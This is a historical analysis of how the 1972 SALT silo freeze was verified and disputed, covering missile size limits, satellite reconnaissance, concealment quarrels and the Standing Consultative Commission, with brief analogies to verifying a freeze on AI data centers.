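Missile volume could increase by more than 60 percent under a rule that allowed silos to grow by at most 52 percent, because a missile does not fill its silo. How large a missile can be depends as much on the space left around the missile as on the size of the shaft.

A limit on silo dimensions was a weak limit on missiles, because a silo could hold a much larger missile with little or no enlargement. In a hypothetical shaft 3 meters wide, a missile 2 meters wide takes up 44 percent of the cross-section, and one 2.5 meters wide takes up 69 percent. If both are equally long, the wider missile has 56 percent more volume. If the owner then widens the shaft by the permitted 15 percent and keeps the clearance of the 2.5-meter missile, he can install a missile of the same length with more than twice the volume of the first.

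Much of the clearance around a missile in its silo is for exhaust. In a conventional or "hot" launch, the main engines ignite at the bottom of the silo, and the flame and gas escape past the missile or through ducts. In a "cold" launch, gas from a separate generator pushes the missile out of a canister, and the main engines ignite only after it clears the silo. The silo therefore doesn't need space for engine exhaust, so the missile and canister can fill more of it.

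Cold launch, in which a missile's engines ignite after it leaves the silo, helps to explain how the Soviet Union fit larger missiles into its old silos. The SS-17 and SS-18 were launched this way. But the engines of the SS-19, the missile at the center of the dispute, ignited inside the silo, so its designers had to make room for it through a closer fit and whatever enlargement the rules allowed.

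Cold launch also weakened the freeze by making silos easier to reload, because it damages them less. The Interim Agreement limited launchers on the assumption, reasonable in 1972, that each silo represented one missile ready to fire, and it had no rule on reloading. The SALT panel of the House Armed Services Committee concluded in December 1978 that the Soviet Union could already reload SS-17 and SS-18 silos, and witnesses told the panel that reloading would take only hours.

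SALT II prohibited "rapid reload" systems without defining the term, which American officials informally took to mean reloading in under 24 hours. In October 1980 Representative Robin Beard, a Republican member of the same committee, disclosed a Soviet exercise in which crews had practiced reloading 25 to 40 SS-18 silos over five days. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that this ran against the intent of the treaty, though not clearly against its language. Beard released the intelligence a month before a presidential election and wanted to discredit SALT II. The exercise is also weak evidence that crews could reload silos during a nuclear war, when the other side would have strong reason to attack them. Still, the Soviets might have had a second missile for each silo, and counting silos would not have revealed it.

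A freeze on data centers would have a similar problem if it limited only the size of buildings. An operator could replace old chips with faster ones, or pack chips more densely, without enlarging anything a satellite can see.

### The charge of violation and Graybeal's reply

Critics of SALT treated the SS-19 as proof of Soviet bad faith. The Heritage Foundation argued that a significant move from light toward heavy missiles contradicted the purpose of the negotiations and so violated the spirit of SALT I. Melvin Laird, who had defended the agreement before Congress as Secretary of Defense in 1972, later wrote that the Soviet Union had "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously" violated its treaties. Graybeal thought Laird had stretched the facts considerably.

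By his own account, the negotiators were trying to prevent the Soviet Union from putting an SS-9 into an SS-11 silo. When they could not get a limit on missile volume, they settled for a limit on silo dimensions, which did keep the SS-9 out. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the limit did not solve the SS-19 problem and that "no one should have dreamed that it solved it". He called the "spirit of the agreement" an American invention with little, if any, meaning for the Soviets.

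Graybeal was right on the legal question. The State Department, which had made the complaint, also concluded that the SS-19's size was not a violation. The United States raised eight compliance questions but did not allege in any of them that the Soviet Union had enlarged a silo by more than 15 percent, although one concerned a net that could have hidden the dimensions of a test silo.

The Heritage Foundation's paper also claims that, at the time of signing, American negotiators believed both sides accepted the general definition in the unilateral statement. This is hard to believe, because the statement opens with regret that the Soviet delegation "has not been willing to agree on a common definition".

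A critic could make a better argument from Article II alone. The article prohibits converting light launchers for heavy missiles, and "heavy" has some meaning even though the treaty does not define it. If the SS-19 was heavy in any ordinary sense, putting it into SS-11 silos was a breach, whatever the status of the American statement. But the parties had agreed on only two Soviet reference points, a light SS-11 and a heavy SS-9. The SS-19 was between them, and nothing in the text shows where the line falls. The United States had asked for a line, failed to get one and signed anyway, so it could hardly have insisted afterward on the line it had wanted.

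Graybeal's reply is less convincing as an answer to Congress, which had approved the agreement partly because of what the administration told it. On 15 June 1972 Henry Kissinger assured a White House briefing that "verifiable provisions and criteria" reinforced the ban on converting light missiles into heavy ones, citing the ban on significantly enlarging silos. This was accurate for the SS-9, but a listener could easily have concluded that the silo rule also kept light missiles from getting heavier. At a press briefing that day, Kissinger warned that a Soviet challenge to numbers "about which we have left absolutely no doubt as to our interpretation" would threaten the whole new relationship with Moscow.

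Graybeal knew that this had left some resentment. While he was commissioner, someone on Capitol Hill told him that if the SS-19 was not a technical violation, it surely violated the agreement "as presented to Congress". He acknowledged that some of the explanations given in 1972 indicated that the unilateral statement and other means would control the problem. But he thought that presentations to Congress could not change what the two governments had agreed. He was right, and that is a good reason to be careful with such presentations. The administration seems to have oversold the agreement to Congress, and the Soviet Union got much of the blame.

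To prevent a repetition, Senator John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, proposed that the Senate either get Soviet agreement to the American interpretations of SALT II or approve the treaty with a warning that breaching them would be grounds for ending it. Robert Buchheim agreed that unilateral statements were not binding, but thought they were useful for conveying what the United States had in mind. Graybeal thought the 1972 statement on mobile launchers might have helped discourage the Soviet Union from deploying the SS-16, which it had tested and could have put into service. He said the statement on heavy missiles "clearly had no effect", and warned the senators against treating Soviet silence as consent.

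### The size limits in SALT II

SALT II defined a heavy ICBM, which the 1972 agreement had not done. Under SALT II, an ICBM is heavy if its launch-weight or its throw-weight is greater than that of the heaviest light ICBM either side had deployed when the treaty was signed. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, the mechanism that releases and aims them, and any decoys or other devices for getting past defenses.

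Throw-weight is a better measure of a heavy missile than volume because it limits the warheads the missile can carry, but it is harder to observe. Analysts can estimate a missile's volume from its outline, but estimating its throw-weight depends much more on flight-test data.

The definition is circular if read alone, since it assumes that everyone knows which missiles are light. In practice both sides accepted the SS-19 as the heaviest light ICBM, and so as the upper limit of the permitted class, although Washington had called it inconsistent with the 1972 U.S. position. The treaty does not state the missile's weight. The United States said it would use 90,000 kilograms of launch-weight and 3,600 kilograms of throw-weight, and the Soviet side said nothing. Glenn complained that the negotiators had "gone down the same track". McCrory replied that these figures applied to the new light ICBM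 that the United States intended to build, not to the Soviet missile.

Both views have some merit. The United States did not need Soviet consent to announce the limits for its own missile, and the announcement would give it a defense if the Soviets later objected. But the figures would not have settled a dispute over a new Soviet missile slightly heavier than 90,000 kilograms.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* has several other limits that would have made a second SS-19 dispute less likely:

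- It repeats the ban on converting light launchers for heavy missiles and adds an upper limit for heavy missiles, which could not exceed the launch-weight or throw-weight of the heaviest one already deployed.
- Each side could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. An existing type counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight changed by more than 5 percent, with an exception for some reductions in weight.
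- Neither side could test or deploy an existing type with more warheads than it had already carried in a flight test.

The 1972 Interim Agreement controlled the size of missiles with one undefined adjective and a percentage that could be read in several ways. SALT II used measured quantities, a baseline date and a tolerance, which would have required far more from American intelligence. It never entered into force, so nobody found out how well its definitions would have worked.

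### More warheads in the same silos

In 1972 senior officials expected the freeze to limit improvements to Soviet missiles as well as the number of them. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the limit on force size would "probably slow or interrupt" the development of Soviet capabilities. Lieutenant General Royal Allison, a member of the American delegation, estimated that the Soviet Union would not both put MIRVs on all its SS-9s and deploy accurate new systems.

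Two years later the Soviet Union began deploying the first of four new types of ICBM. Three carried MIRVs and went into silos that Article I allowed the Soviet Union to keep. The fourth was the single-warhead SS-16, which SALT II would have banned. The following table gives the highest number of warheads tested on each type of missile by May 1979. SALT II set the same numbers as maximums, except for Minuteman III, which it limited to fewer warheads.

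| Missile | Class | Silos it went into | Most warheads tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-17 | light | SS-11 | 4 |
| SS-19 | light | SS-11 | 6 |
| SS-18 | heavy | SS-9 | 10 |
| Minuteman III | light | Minuteman | 7, but no more than 3 deployed |

SALT II allowed each side 820 launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs. Beard put the Soviet Union's permitted SS-18 silos at 326. At ten warheads per missile, those silos could hold 3,260 warheads, about twice the total number of Soviet ICBM launchers in 1972. The other 494 launchers could add about 2,000 warheads if they all held SS-17s and about 3,000 if they all held SS-19s, for a total of roughly 5,200 to 6,200. This is the most the treaty would have allowed on these types. The number in place in 1980 was probably lower, since not every missile had to carry the maximum.

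The United States did the same on a smaller scale, as it had planned to when it signed. Kissinger's staff had expected MIRVs to add about 1,000 warheads to American land-based missiles. This meant replacing single-warhead missiles with the three-warhead Minuteman III in about 500 silos, half the Minuteman force. The smaller American missiles could not match the Soviet total on land, but the United States also had MIRVs on its submarines, whose Poseidon missile had flown with as many as fourteen warheads.

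Neither government needed a new ICBM silo to add warheads. Laird had told senators in 1972 that the agreement "applied brakes to the momentum of Soviet strategic missile deployments". It stopped the growth in the number of Soviet ICBM launchers, but missiles in the existing launchers could carry several thousand more warheads without violating Article I, Article II or the 15 percent rule.

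## How each side watched the other's silos from space

The ban on new and relocated silos relied on each government spotting the other's construction work from orbit. Crews needed many months to dig a silo's shaft, line it with concrete and steel and fit a heavy door, so analysts could photograph the same spot repeatedly and compare the pictures. A typical silo also had a security fence, a road strong enough for missile transporters and a few support buildings, and it belonged to a group of similar sites spread over the same area. Few civilian projects look like that. Mines also have deep shafts, but mining companies do not sink them in spaced groups with a fence around each one.

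American analysts had been looking for these signs for years, so monitoring the freeze largely continued existing work. In 1960 Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, set up a committee on what satellites should photograph. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A “Rifle” in Space*, one of the committee's three goals for a new close-look satellite was to locate suspected Soviet ICBM sites.

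### The satellites and how often they looked

The Interim Agreement does not mention satellites. *Looking Closer and Looking Broader* (McDonald and Widlake, 2012) explains that its phrase "national technical means" stood for satellite reconnaissance, which Washington was then unwilling to acknowledge in public. The phrase could also include radars and other sensors, but for silos it mostly meant photographs. McDonald and Widlake wrote for the history center of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, so they know the subject well and are rather proud of it.

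The satellites of the period used film, which they dropped to Earth in capsules that aircraft caught in mid-air. Some satellites searched wide areas, and others took close-up pictures of particular sites.

| Satellite | First used | Task | Smallest separation visible on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corona | 1960 | wide search | 10 to 20 feet (3 to 6 m) by 1963 |
| Gambit-1 | 1963 | close look | about 2 feet (0.6 m) |
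| Gambit-3 | 1966 | close look | under 2 feet; the best figure was still secret in 2012 |
| Hexagon | 1971 | wide search | 2 to 3 feet (0.6 to 0.9 m) |

The last column gives the smallest distance between two objects at which they appear separate in a photograph. The Hexagon figure comes from the Space.com article *Declassified US Spy Satellites Reveal Rare Look at Secret Cold War Space*. A silo pit is several meters wide, so Hexagon's photographs could show it clearly.

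Hexagon mattered most for the freeze because it combined wide coverage with fine detail. The CIA had wanted a satellite that could cover as much ground as Corona at the resolution of Gambit, according to the preface to Burnett's *Hexagon (KH-9) Mapping Camera Program and Evolution* (2012). One Hexagon frame covered an area about 300 nautical miles wide and 17 long, or about 17,300 square kilometers. About 1,300 frames, without overlap, would cover the Soviet Union. When Hexagon photographs showed something new, the NRO pointed a Gambit at it.

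Coverage had gaps. The NRO's *Declassified Records* lists 20 Hexagon missions between June 1971 and April 1986. Space.com gives 124 days per mission, which would put a Hexagon in orbit for less than half of that period. Each mission sent back four capsules, or roughly one a month. Gambit-3 flew about three times a year, on missions of five to 126 days, and Spaceflight Now reports that it returned film twice per mission. An analyst might therefore see a new excavation several weeks, or sometimes a few months, after work began. That was soon enough to catch a project that took many months, but a crew could finish a brief job at a silo between one set of pictures and the next.

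Clouds also blocked the satellites' view at times. As an illustration, if clouds hid a site on seven passes out of ten, and the weather on each pass were independent of the others, the chance of ten passes all failing would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. For twenty passes, it would be below 0.1 percent. Real weather isn't independent from pass to pass, because one overcast week can spoil several in a row. Still, a pit that stays open for months is likely to be visible on at least one pass.

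Some accounts from the time were more optimistic about the technology. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), which two Ohio State University researchers prepared for a mock Senate hearing, argues that satellites were best suited to checking numerical limits and could detect new silo construction. But it also says that "Big Bird", the popular name for Hexagon, carried infrared sensors, live television and radar that worked through cloud. McDonald and Widlake describe only film cameras on Hexagon. The researchers had no access to the secret program and probably repeated what the press believed, so their claims about cloud and darkness deserve less weight than their point about numerical limits.

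### What photographs measured well and what they measured poorly

Satellite photographs were best at showing how many silos there were and where they stood, but it is harder to say how large the errors in the count were. Gordon Humphrey, a Republican senator arguing against SALT II, claims in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (1980) that American intelligence miscounted both Soviet ICBMs and submarine missiles during SALT I, usually on the low side and mostly because of bad analysis. He gives no figure for the errors, and it is unclear whether he meant that analysts missed silos or misclassified them.

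In one miscount with known figures, the American estimate in 1975 missed 17 submarine launchers, about 2 percent of all Soviet submarine launchers. Silos stay in one place, unlike submarines, so this miscount is poor evidence of how well the CIA counted silos.

A silo's purpose was harder to establish than its existence. For example, satellites showed a new type of silo in 1973, well before American officials were satisfied that it was for launch control.

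Photographs revealed the most while a silo was still open. According to The Space Review, a high-resolution picture of a silo under construction would let analysts measure the thickness of its concrete walls, which affects how well it can survive an attack. Once the door was in place, a satellite could photograph only the top. The missile itself was visible mainly when crews were moving or loading it.

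This is one reason analysts were slow to establish the size of new missiles, including the SS-19. Volume is also hard to estimate because a 5 percent error in the diameter makes the volume wrong by about 10 percent. On a missile 2.5 meters wide, 5 percent is only 12.5 centimeters, far less than the smallest separation Hexagon could resolve. Analysts can locate an edge more precisely than that, especially with several pictures, but they had little margin for error. For new missiles, they also relied on radar tracking of flight tests and on telemetry, the technical data a missile radios to the ground.

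Citing unnamed reports, Humphrey put the American uncertainty about the volume of Soviet ICBMs at around 10 percent. He asked how anyone could enforce SALT II, which he said allowed volume to increase by only 5 percent. He misstated the rule, which limited length and diameter separately, not volume. A missile that grew by 5 percent in both length and diameter would gain about 16 percent in volume, which analysts might well have noticed. Comparing an old missile with a new one can also be more accurate than measuring either alone, if the same errors affect both measurements. Humphrey's objection is stronger for a small change in one dimension. A missile 6 percent longer than its predecessor would have broken the rule, but analysts could not have detected the violation from its volume alone.

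This problem mattered less for the 1972 freeze because analysts could check Article I by looking for new silos, without knowing exactly what was inside them.

### What Article V protected

Article V has three paragraphs, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in full. The first has each government check compliance with its own technical means, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". The second prohibits interference with the other side's means, provided they operate in that manner. In practice this protected satellites, but probably not reconnaissance aircraft that flew over Soviet territory without permission.

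In 1975 American officials investigated whether the Soviet Union had violated the ban on interference by trying to "blind" some American satellites with something like a laser. Analysts concluded that large fires along broken natural gas pipelines had caused the events, and that American monitoring had not suffered. The State Department's 1979 report, printed by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, also notes that it was legal to develop an antisatellite weapon but not to use one against the satellites that monitored the agreement.

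The third paragraph bans "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by national technical means. A government could break this rule only by hiding something on purpose in a way that made a provision of the agreement harder to check, so it could still hide things the agreement did not limit. Some American commentators argued that the Soviet Union broke the rule by encoding its telemetry. The State Department replied that encoding would be a breach if it impeded verification, but that it did not think this had happened.

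Sidney Graybeal thought the negotiators were right not to list the prohibited measures. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a precise definition would have invited the Soviet Union to design around it. General wording made it easier to challenge new practices, and Washington did not have to reveal which information it depended on. But the Soviet Union also used the general wording to challenge American practices.

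The paragraph ends with an exception, that the obligation "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". Without it, either side could have demanded that the other remove the roof of an existing shipyard or stop sheltering workers from snow. The American delegation seems to have worried about the exception's effect. On 20 May 1972 it issued a unilateral statement, headed "Covered Facilities", stressing Article V's importance for submarines at their berths and during fitting out.

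The exception made disputes likely because the agreement did not record either side's practices in 1972. Each government knew its own practices far better than the other did. The agreement also did not define how much a practice could change before it stopped being "current", so a crew that had always worked under a small cover might claim the right to a larger one. And whichever country had concealed more before 1972 could go on concealing more afterwards. Graybeal advised the senators that, when judging how the Soviet Union might cheat, it was important to evaluate both its normal practices and possible "altered" ones. Analysts therefore needed a good record of what Soviet crews had done before anyone had a reason to object.

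The same exception would matter a good deal for data centers, since builders usually put on the roof before they install the computers.

### Soviet concealment in 1974 and the net of 1977

The United States had watched Soviet concealment practices since before the agreement. In 1974 it found that concealment connected with strategic weapons programs had increased substantially. The State Department's report does not describe the measures. None of them prevented the United States from checking compliance, but U.S. officials told the Soviet side they were worried that this could change if the pattern of concealment continued to expand. In early 1975, after further analysis, U.S. officials concluded that the pattern no longer appeared to be expanding.

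This was a limited result. The State Department did not claim that the Soviet Union had removed its existing concealment, or that American complaints were the reason concealment had stopped growing. In 1980, Humphrey still described a "massive" Soviet camouflage effort since 1972. Both accounts could be true, because the effort could have stopped growing but remained large.

American officials nevertheless had good reason to focus on the trend in concealment. Article V protected the practices of 1972, so concealment that had merely continued was hard to challenge, but a sharp increase suggested that those practices had changed. Graybeal ranked the matter fifth among the eight compliance questions the United States raised.

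The second case began in early 1977, when American officials observed a large net over an ICBM test silo that Soviet crews were converting. They first raised it in the SALT II talks, where the delegations were already discussing deliberate concealment. They also argued that the net could impede verification of the Interim Agreement, particularly its rule against significantly increasing silo dimensions.

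The Soviet side replied that the Interim Agreement did not apply to this activity. Agreed Statement D gives this position some support, because it allows the conversion of launchers at test ranges and treats them separately from operational ones. But the limit on silo dimensions covers "land-based ICBM silo launchers" and makes no exception for test ranges. A converted test silo was also likely to show how the Soviet Union meant to modify its operational silos later. The American reading was therefore somewhat stronger, although the text does not settle the matter.

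The Soviet Union later took the net down without accepting the American argument. Graybeal ranked this case seventh.

### The shelters over Minuteman silos

The United States had been covering its silos for longer than the Soviet Union had. From 1962, its crews put shelters over Minuteman silos to keep out the weather, first during construction and then during modernization. In 1973 they switched to much larger prefabricated shelters while modernizing the silos and strengthening them against attack.

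| Period | Floor area of each shelter |
|---|---|
| 1962 to 1972 | 300 or 700 square feet (28 or 65 m²) |
| 1973 to early 1977 | about 2,700 square feet (250 m²) |
| 1977 to May 1979 | a little over half of that |
| after May 1979 | no shelters |

The Soviet side objected that the shelters could count as deliberate concealment and wanted them removed. The United States answered that they only protected against the weather. Graybeal considered this the only "real and legitimate" question that the Soviet Union raised about American compliance.

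Between four and twelve shelters were in place at any time, across a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Each stayed over a silo for ten days to four weeks before crews could move it to another. If crews used the shelters continuously, they could have covered about 50 silos a year at the lowest rate and more than 400 at the highest. The Soviet Union could photograph each silo before and after the work but could not see the work itself, which might have included enlarging the silo or installing a missile with more warheads.

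The exception for current practices did not clearly cover the American shelters of 1973. Crews had used shelters before 1972, but the new ones were nearly four times the size of the largest earlier ones. The United States relied more on the word "deliberate", arguing that the shelters were meant to keep out snow and rain. That was probably true, but a satellite could not confirm it, and the Soviet Union had little reason to take it on trust.

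In early 1977 the two governments confirmed that neither should cover its silos with shelters that impeded verification. The United States then reduced the size of its shelters by almost 50 percent. They were still nearly twice as large as the biggest of the old ones, and the Soviet side said they continued to hinder its satellites. The United States replied that it had always complied and did not need to do more.

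This was awkward for the United States, because it was objecting to the Soviet net in the same year. It defended its own shelters by citing their purpose, but argued that any covering that hid work at a silo, such as the net, could reduce trust between the two sides. A Soviet official could have made the same argument about the shelters.

SALT II gave the Soviet Union a stronger argument against the shelters. Because the new treaty would limit launchers for missiles with MIRVs, Soviet satellites had to distinguish Minuteman III silos from those of the single-warhead Minuteman II. In November 1978 the Soviet delegation complained that the two were hard to tell apart and that the shelters made the problem worse. The United States repeated that it was not concealing anything, but offered to stop using the shelters and did so in May 1979.

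The two delegations then recorded a common understanding that neither side would cover ICBM silos with shelters that impeded verification. This rule was better than the general language of 1972 because it depended on what a shelter hid rather than why it was there.

### Monitoring and verification

In the disputes over the net and the shelters, each side could see the covering but they disagreed about whether the agreement allowed it, so better photographs would not have resolved either dispute. Graybeal described this to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as the difference between monitoring and verification. Intelligence agencies do the monitoring, reporting what the other side is doing and how well they can observe it. For verification, policy officials use that information to judge whether an activity is a violation and decide how to respond.

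They also have to decide how much monitoring is enough. The Carter administration defended SALT II as "adequately" verifiable, and Graybeal advised senators to ask anyone who used that phrase what they meant by it. Someone who thinks a small nuclear force is enough to deter an attack may accept gaps in monitoring that would alarm someone who thinks deterrence is fragile. As a practical test, the Mershon Center proposed that verification is adequate if the chance of timely discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation.

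The silo freeze did well on this test. One secret silo would have added less than a tenth of a percent to the Soviet force, and a useful number would have been much harder to hide. If each secret silo had a 90 percent chance of escaping notice, the chance of all 50 escaping would be about half of one percent. The Mershon researchers made a similar calculation for a new weapon. They assumed only a 50 percent chance of detection at each of four stages, from development to deployment, and found a 6 percent chance that the program would go undetected.

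Both calculations assume that the chances are independent, which is their main weakness. A government that found a reliable way to hide one silo could use it for the other 49, so even a few nets and shelters are worth taking seriously.

Graybeal also thought that Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating, which meant that Washington should not reveal how much its satellites could see. But he wanted the American public to trust the monitoring too, and it is hard to reassure people about a capability without describing it. He acknowledged the conflict and thought that protecting intelligence sources should come first. That may have been the right choice, but it left most senators and nearly all voters to rely on official assurances.

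Humphrey did not accept those assurances. He thought the main weakness was in analysis and enforcement, not in collecting intelligence. He quoted Admiral Elmo Zumwalt's charge that Henry Kissinger had key intelligence withheld for more than two months in six cases, and for almost six months in one of them. Humphrey and Zumwalt were both critics of SALT policy, and the charge needs better evidence than Humphrey's article provides. If it is true, the officials judging Soviet compliance sometimes lacked information the government already had, and better satellites would not have helped them.

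## The launch-control silos and how compliance disputes were handled

In 1973 American satellites photographed silos of an unfamiliar design under construction at Soviet launch sites. If they were for ICBMs, the Soviet Union had broken the central rule of the freeze about a year after signing it. The Soviet government said they were launch-control silos, for firing the missiles in other silos. American officials called them III-X silos.

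Sidney Graybeal ranked the launch-control silos second in importance among the eight compliance questions the United States raised, behind a question about an air defense radar under the ABM Treaty. The silo question was the only one about whether the Soviet Union was building additional silo launchers, and it stayed open for nearly four years.

### What the new silos were for

The Pentagon set out the early history in January 1976, in a paper it drafted for Congress after public charges of Soviet cheating. Connor, a White House aide, forwarded the paper to the national security adviser with President Gerald Ford's comment that it "may answer responsible critics" (*SALT Compliance*, 1976). The Pentagon wanted to show that the government had been vigilant, but it was frank about what it did not know.

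When the two governments signed the agreement, the Soviet Union had about 90 silos under construction, all of which were included in the American estimate of 1,618 launchers. Soviet crews began building the additional silos in early 1973. Nixon raised them with Brezhnev during his visit to Washington in late June, and the two governments had exchanged several notes about them by early July. The Soviets said the silos were for launch control. Some officials in Washington had guessed this but could not yet confirm it.

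Through the rest of 1973 and all of 1974, crews started more silos of the same type near older launch-control facilities. The location fitted the Soviet explanation, because a government that wanted better-protected control posts might well build them near the old ones. As more intelligence came in, American analysts concluded that the silos were probably for launch control. Neither the Pentagon nor the State Department described that intelligence in its public account, so the location is the only specific clue in either account.

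The analysts reached the same conclusion about some of the silos that were under construction in May 1972. The United States had counted every silo under construction as a launcher, so its figure of 1,618 was probably slightly too high. This made no legal difference, because Article I contains no number. But if the negotiators had written the American estimate into the agreement as a ceiling, the Soviet Union could have claimed a right to a few launchers it had never built.

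The number of III-X silos is less certain. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) reports that American surveillance in 1973 found "some 150" under construction. The Pentagon paper also gives a figure of about 150, but as a projection of how many there could be if the Soviet Union followed the same pattern across its whole ICBM force. The paper still treated that total as hypothetical in 1976, so satellites could hardly have counted that many three years earlier. The Heritage Foundation paper, or a press report it relied on, may have mistaken the projection for a count. The projection helps explain why Washington took the matter seriously, since another 150 launchers would have enlarged the Soviet ICBM force by about 9 percent.

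The silos' design also did not show whether they were for launch control or for missiles. The Heritage Foundation cited reports that they were cylindrical, with "blow-away" doors and the kind of suspension equipment found in launchers. The suspension proves little, because a buried control post also needs protection from shock. The doors look more like part of a launcher, but they do not show that the Soviet Union meant to put missiles inside.

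By early 1975, when Ford decided to raise the issue of the silos in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), American officials largely accepted that the silos were for launch control, but now worried that the Soviet Union might later convert them to launch missiles. The American delegation asked about the silos' future capabilities and eventual number. The Soviet side repeated its explanation and added that the silos could not launch missiles.

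A year later the question was still open. According to the paper that Connor forwarded, analysts had found no feature that would clearly rule out conversion. The Soviet Union had also not agreed to a design change that American satellites could observe.

The United States closed the case in early 1977, after more discussions and a review of the intelligence. In a 1979 report printed by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the State Department explained the decision by saying that the silos "were being used as launch-control facilities". It did not mention a design change or claim that conversion was impossible. The United States thus seems to have accepted evidence of how the Soviet Union was using the silos and stopped asking for proof that it could never use them differently. The United States promised to keep watching and to reopen the matter if necessary.

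This probably explains much of the delay. Satellites can photograph a silo while crews are digging it, but evidence of its use comes only after it enters service. The Soviet Union was still starting III-X silos in 1974. A freeze on AI data centers would raise a similar problem if an owner said a large new building full of computers was for another purpose.

### Why the SCC did not hear of the silos until 1975

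Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that compliance issues first reached the SCC in early 1975. This is consistent with the American complaint of 1973, because Nixon made it directly to Brezhnev and officials followed up in diplomatic notes.

The SCC's first session ran from 30 May to 5 July 1973, according to a list in the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), so it was meeting in Geneva while Nixon and Brezhnev were discussing the silos in Washington. But the commission was new, and its first task was to work out dismantling procedures, which took until June 1974. The Soviet Union also bypassed it at first, complaining about the shelters over Minuteman silos through diplomatic channels in 1973 and bringing them to the SCC only in January 1975.

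During SALT I, Kissinger and Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, communicated privately through what officials called the "back channel". The notes about the silos may have gone through it, but the Pentagon's account mentions only exchanges with the Soviet government. Graybeal later advised using the back channel to reinforce the SCC, not to replace it.

American officials took the question to Brezhnev and got an answer within weeks, but they needed more intelligence to find out whether it was true. Neither the back channel nor the SCC could supply much of that intelligence.

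### How the commission worked

The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) by memorandum in December 1972 and adopted its regulations in May 1973. Both documents are in the record of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, who could bring whatever advisers they needed. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The United States called the session of 28 January to 13 February 1975, where it raised the III-X silos, the SS-19 and Soviet concealment.

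Each commissioner was to give advance notice of a subject when possible, but could raise anything within the commission's competence during a meeting. The commissioners could also send each other messages between sessions. The commission could not issue orders, and its rules provided no vote or judge to settle disagreements between the two sides.

The Standing Consultative Commission's charter covered questions of compliance and also "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second phrase helped in the III-X case because it let the United States ask about the silos without first alleging a violation. It worked less well in public, and the Pentagon admitted that officials may have added to the confusion by calling the disputed activities ambiguous.

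Disputes took up only a small part of the SCC's time. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, told the senators that most of the work concerned implementation. He estimated that the time spent on compliance was divided almost equally between Soviet and American conduct. The Soviets insisted on this balance, and when too much of the discussion was about their own activities, they would find something for the Americans to defend.

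The minutes in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974) include an example of the commission's ordinary business. At 10:30 p.m. on 18 June 1974, the Soviet deputy commissioner, Viktor Karpov, telephoned Graybeal to say that word had just arrived from Moscow. They met at eleven at the Soviet mission, where the Soviet commissioner, General G. I. Ustinov, presented a new paragraph on where each side could dismantle old submarines. Graybeal accepted it after adding the words "or destruction" and checking that "plants" meant shipyards.

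The staffs then finished the typing. The commissioners initialed the dismantling procedures in the early hours, and Ustinov offered the Americans champagne. Graybeal said he would tell the press how long the meetings had lasted but not the time of night, to avoid speculation.

The commissioners worked under instructions throughout, and Graybeal got the impression that compliance questions went to the highest level in Moscow. He told the senators that when the Soviet side raised a question, the American delegation cabled it to Washington the same day.

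### Who decided to raise a question

On the American side, only the President could decide to raise a compliance question. The Pentagon paper in Connor describes how a finding reached him under Nixon and Ford:

1. Intelligence analysts compared new information with the terms of the agreements. Only a small number of officials in each department saw the results.
2. If there seemed to be a problem, the analysis went to a working group on compliance, set up in early 1973. The State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the National Security Council staff took part in this work.
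3. Important questions, and any on which the group disagreed, went to a senior committee called the Verification Panel. Others could go straight to the council's staff for a presidential decision.
4. The President decided whether to raise the matter, and it then went to the SCC or through diplomatic channels.

The Carter administration changed the names of the committees but kept much the same procedure.

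Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether there were guidelines for deciding what to raise. Buchheim said common sense ruled out questions that would expose intelligence sources, were trivial, or would use up more intelligence resources than they were worth. A question also had to relate in some way to the terms of an agreement. Beyond that, he thought officials had to decide case by case.

Senator John Glenn doubted that any president would be eager to announce a major violation soon after the Senate approved SALT II, which the administration was spending heavily to promote. Graybeal disagreed, saying that someone who believed in an agreement would raise problems early because an unresolved question would "fester" and undermine it.

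Both arguments are plausible. The dispute over the silos reached Brezhnev within months of the start of construction, which supports Graybeal's argument. But the system relied heavily on the judgment of the President and his advisers, and Congress had little opportunity to review the issues they decided not to raise. Six congressional committees received a record of any understandings reached in the SCC, but not the minutes of the American working group that prepared the options for the President.

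### Protecting sources without losing the argument

To challenge the Soviet Union, the United States had to reveal something about what it knew. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a senior intelligence officer on the American delegation advised on this, and that the need to protect sources largely determined how the delegation raised a question. He knew of no case in which that need had stopped the United States from raising a question or defending its position.

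His example was the SA-5, a Soviet air defense system. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air defense radars against strategic missiles. In 1973 American intelligence detected a signal like the SA-5 radar's during Soviet missile tests, and by early 1975 analysts were reasonably confident of the match. Late in the special session that February, the American side said only that it had indications such a radar might have been tracking missiles reentering the atmosphere, and asked for clarification at the next session. Intelligence did not detect the activity again after late February. The Soviet side denied having tested the radar in a prohibited way, and the United States treated the matter as closed in late April.

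The Soviet Union could end this dispute by switching off a radar, without admitting anything. The dispute over the III-X silos was harder to end because the Soviet Union could not easily undo the construction and apparently needed the silos.

Secrecy also helped the two sides talk. The SCC's regulations barred it from publishing its proceedings unless both commissioners agreed, although the American side held that this gave neither commissioner a veto over his own government. Buchheim said that Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but resented such language in public. They complained in January 1975 about articles in the American press, and in 1978 they objected when the US government published a paper on compliance.

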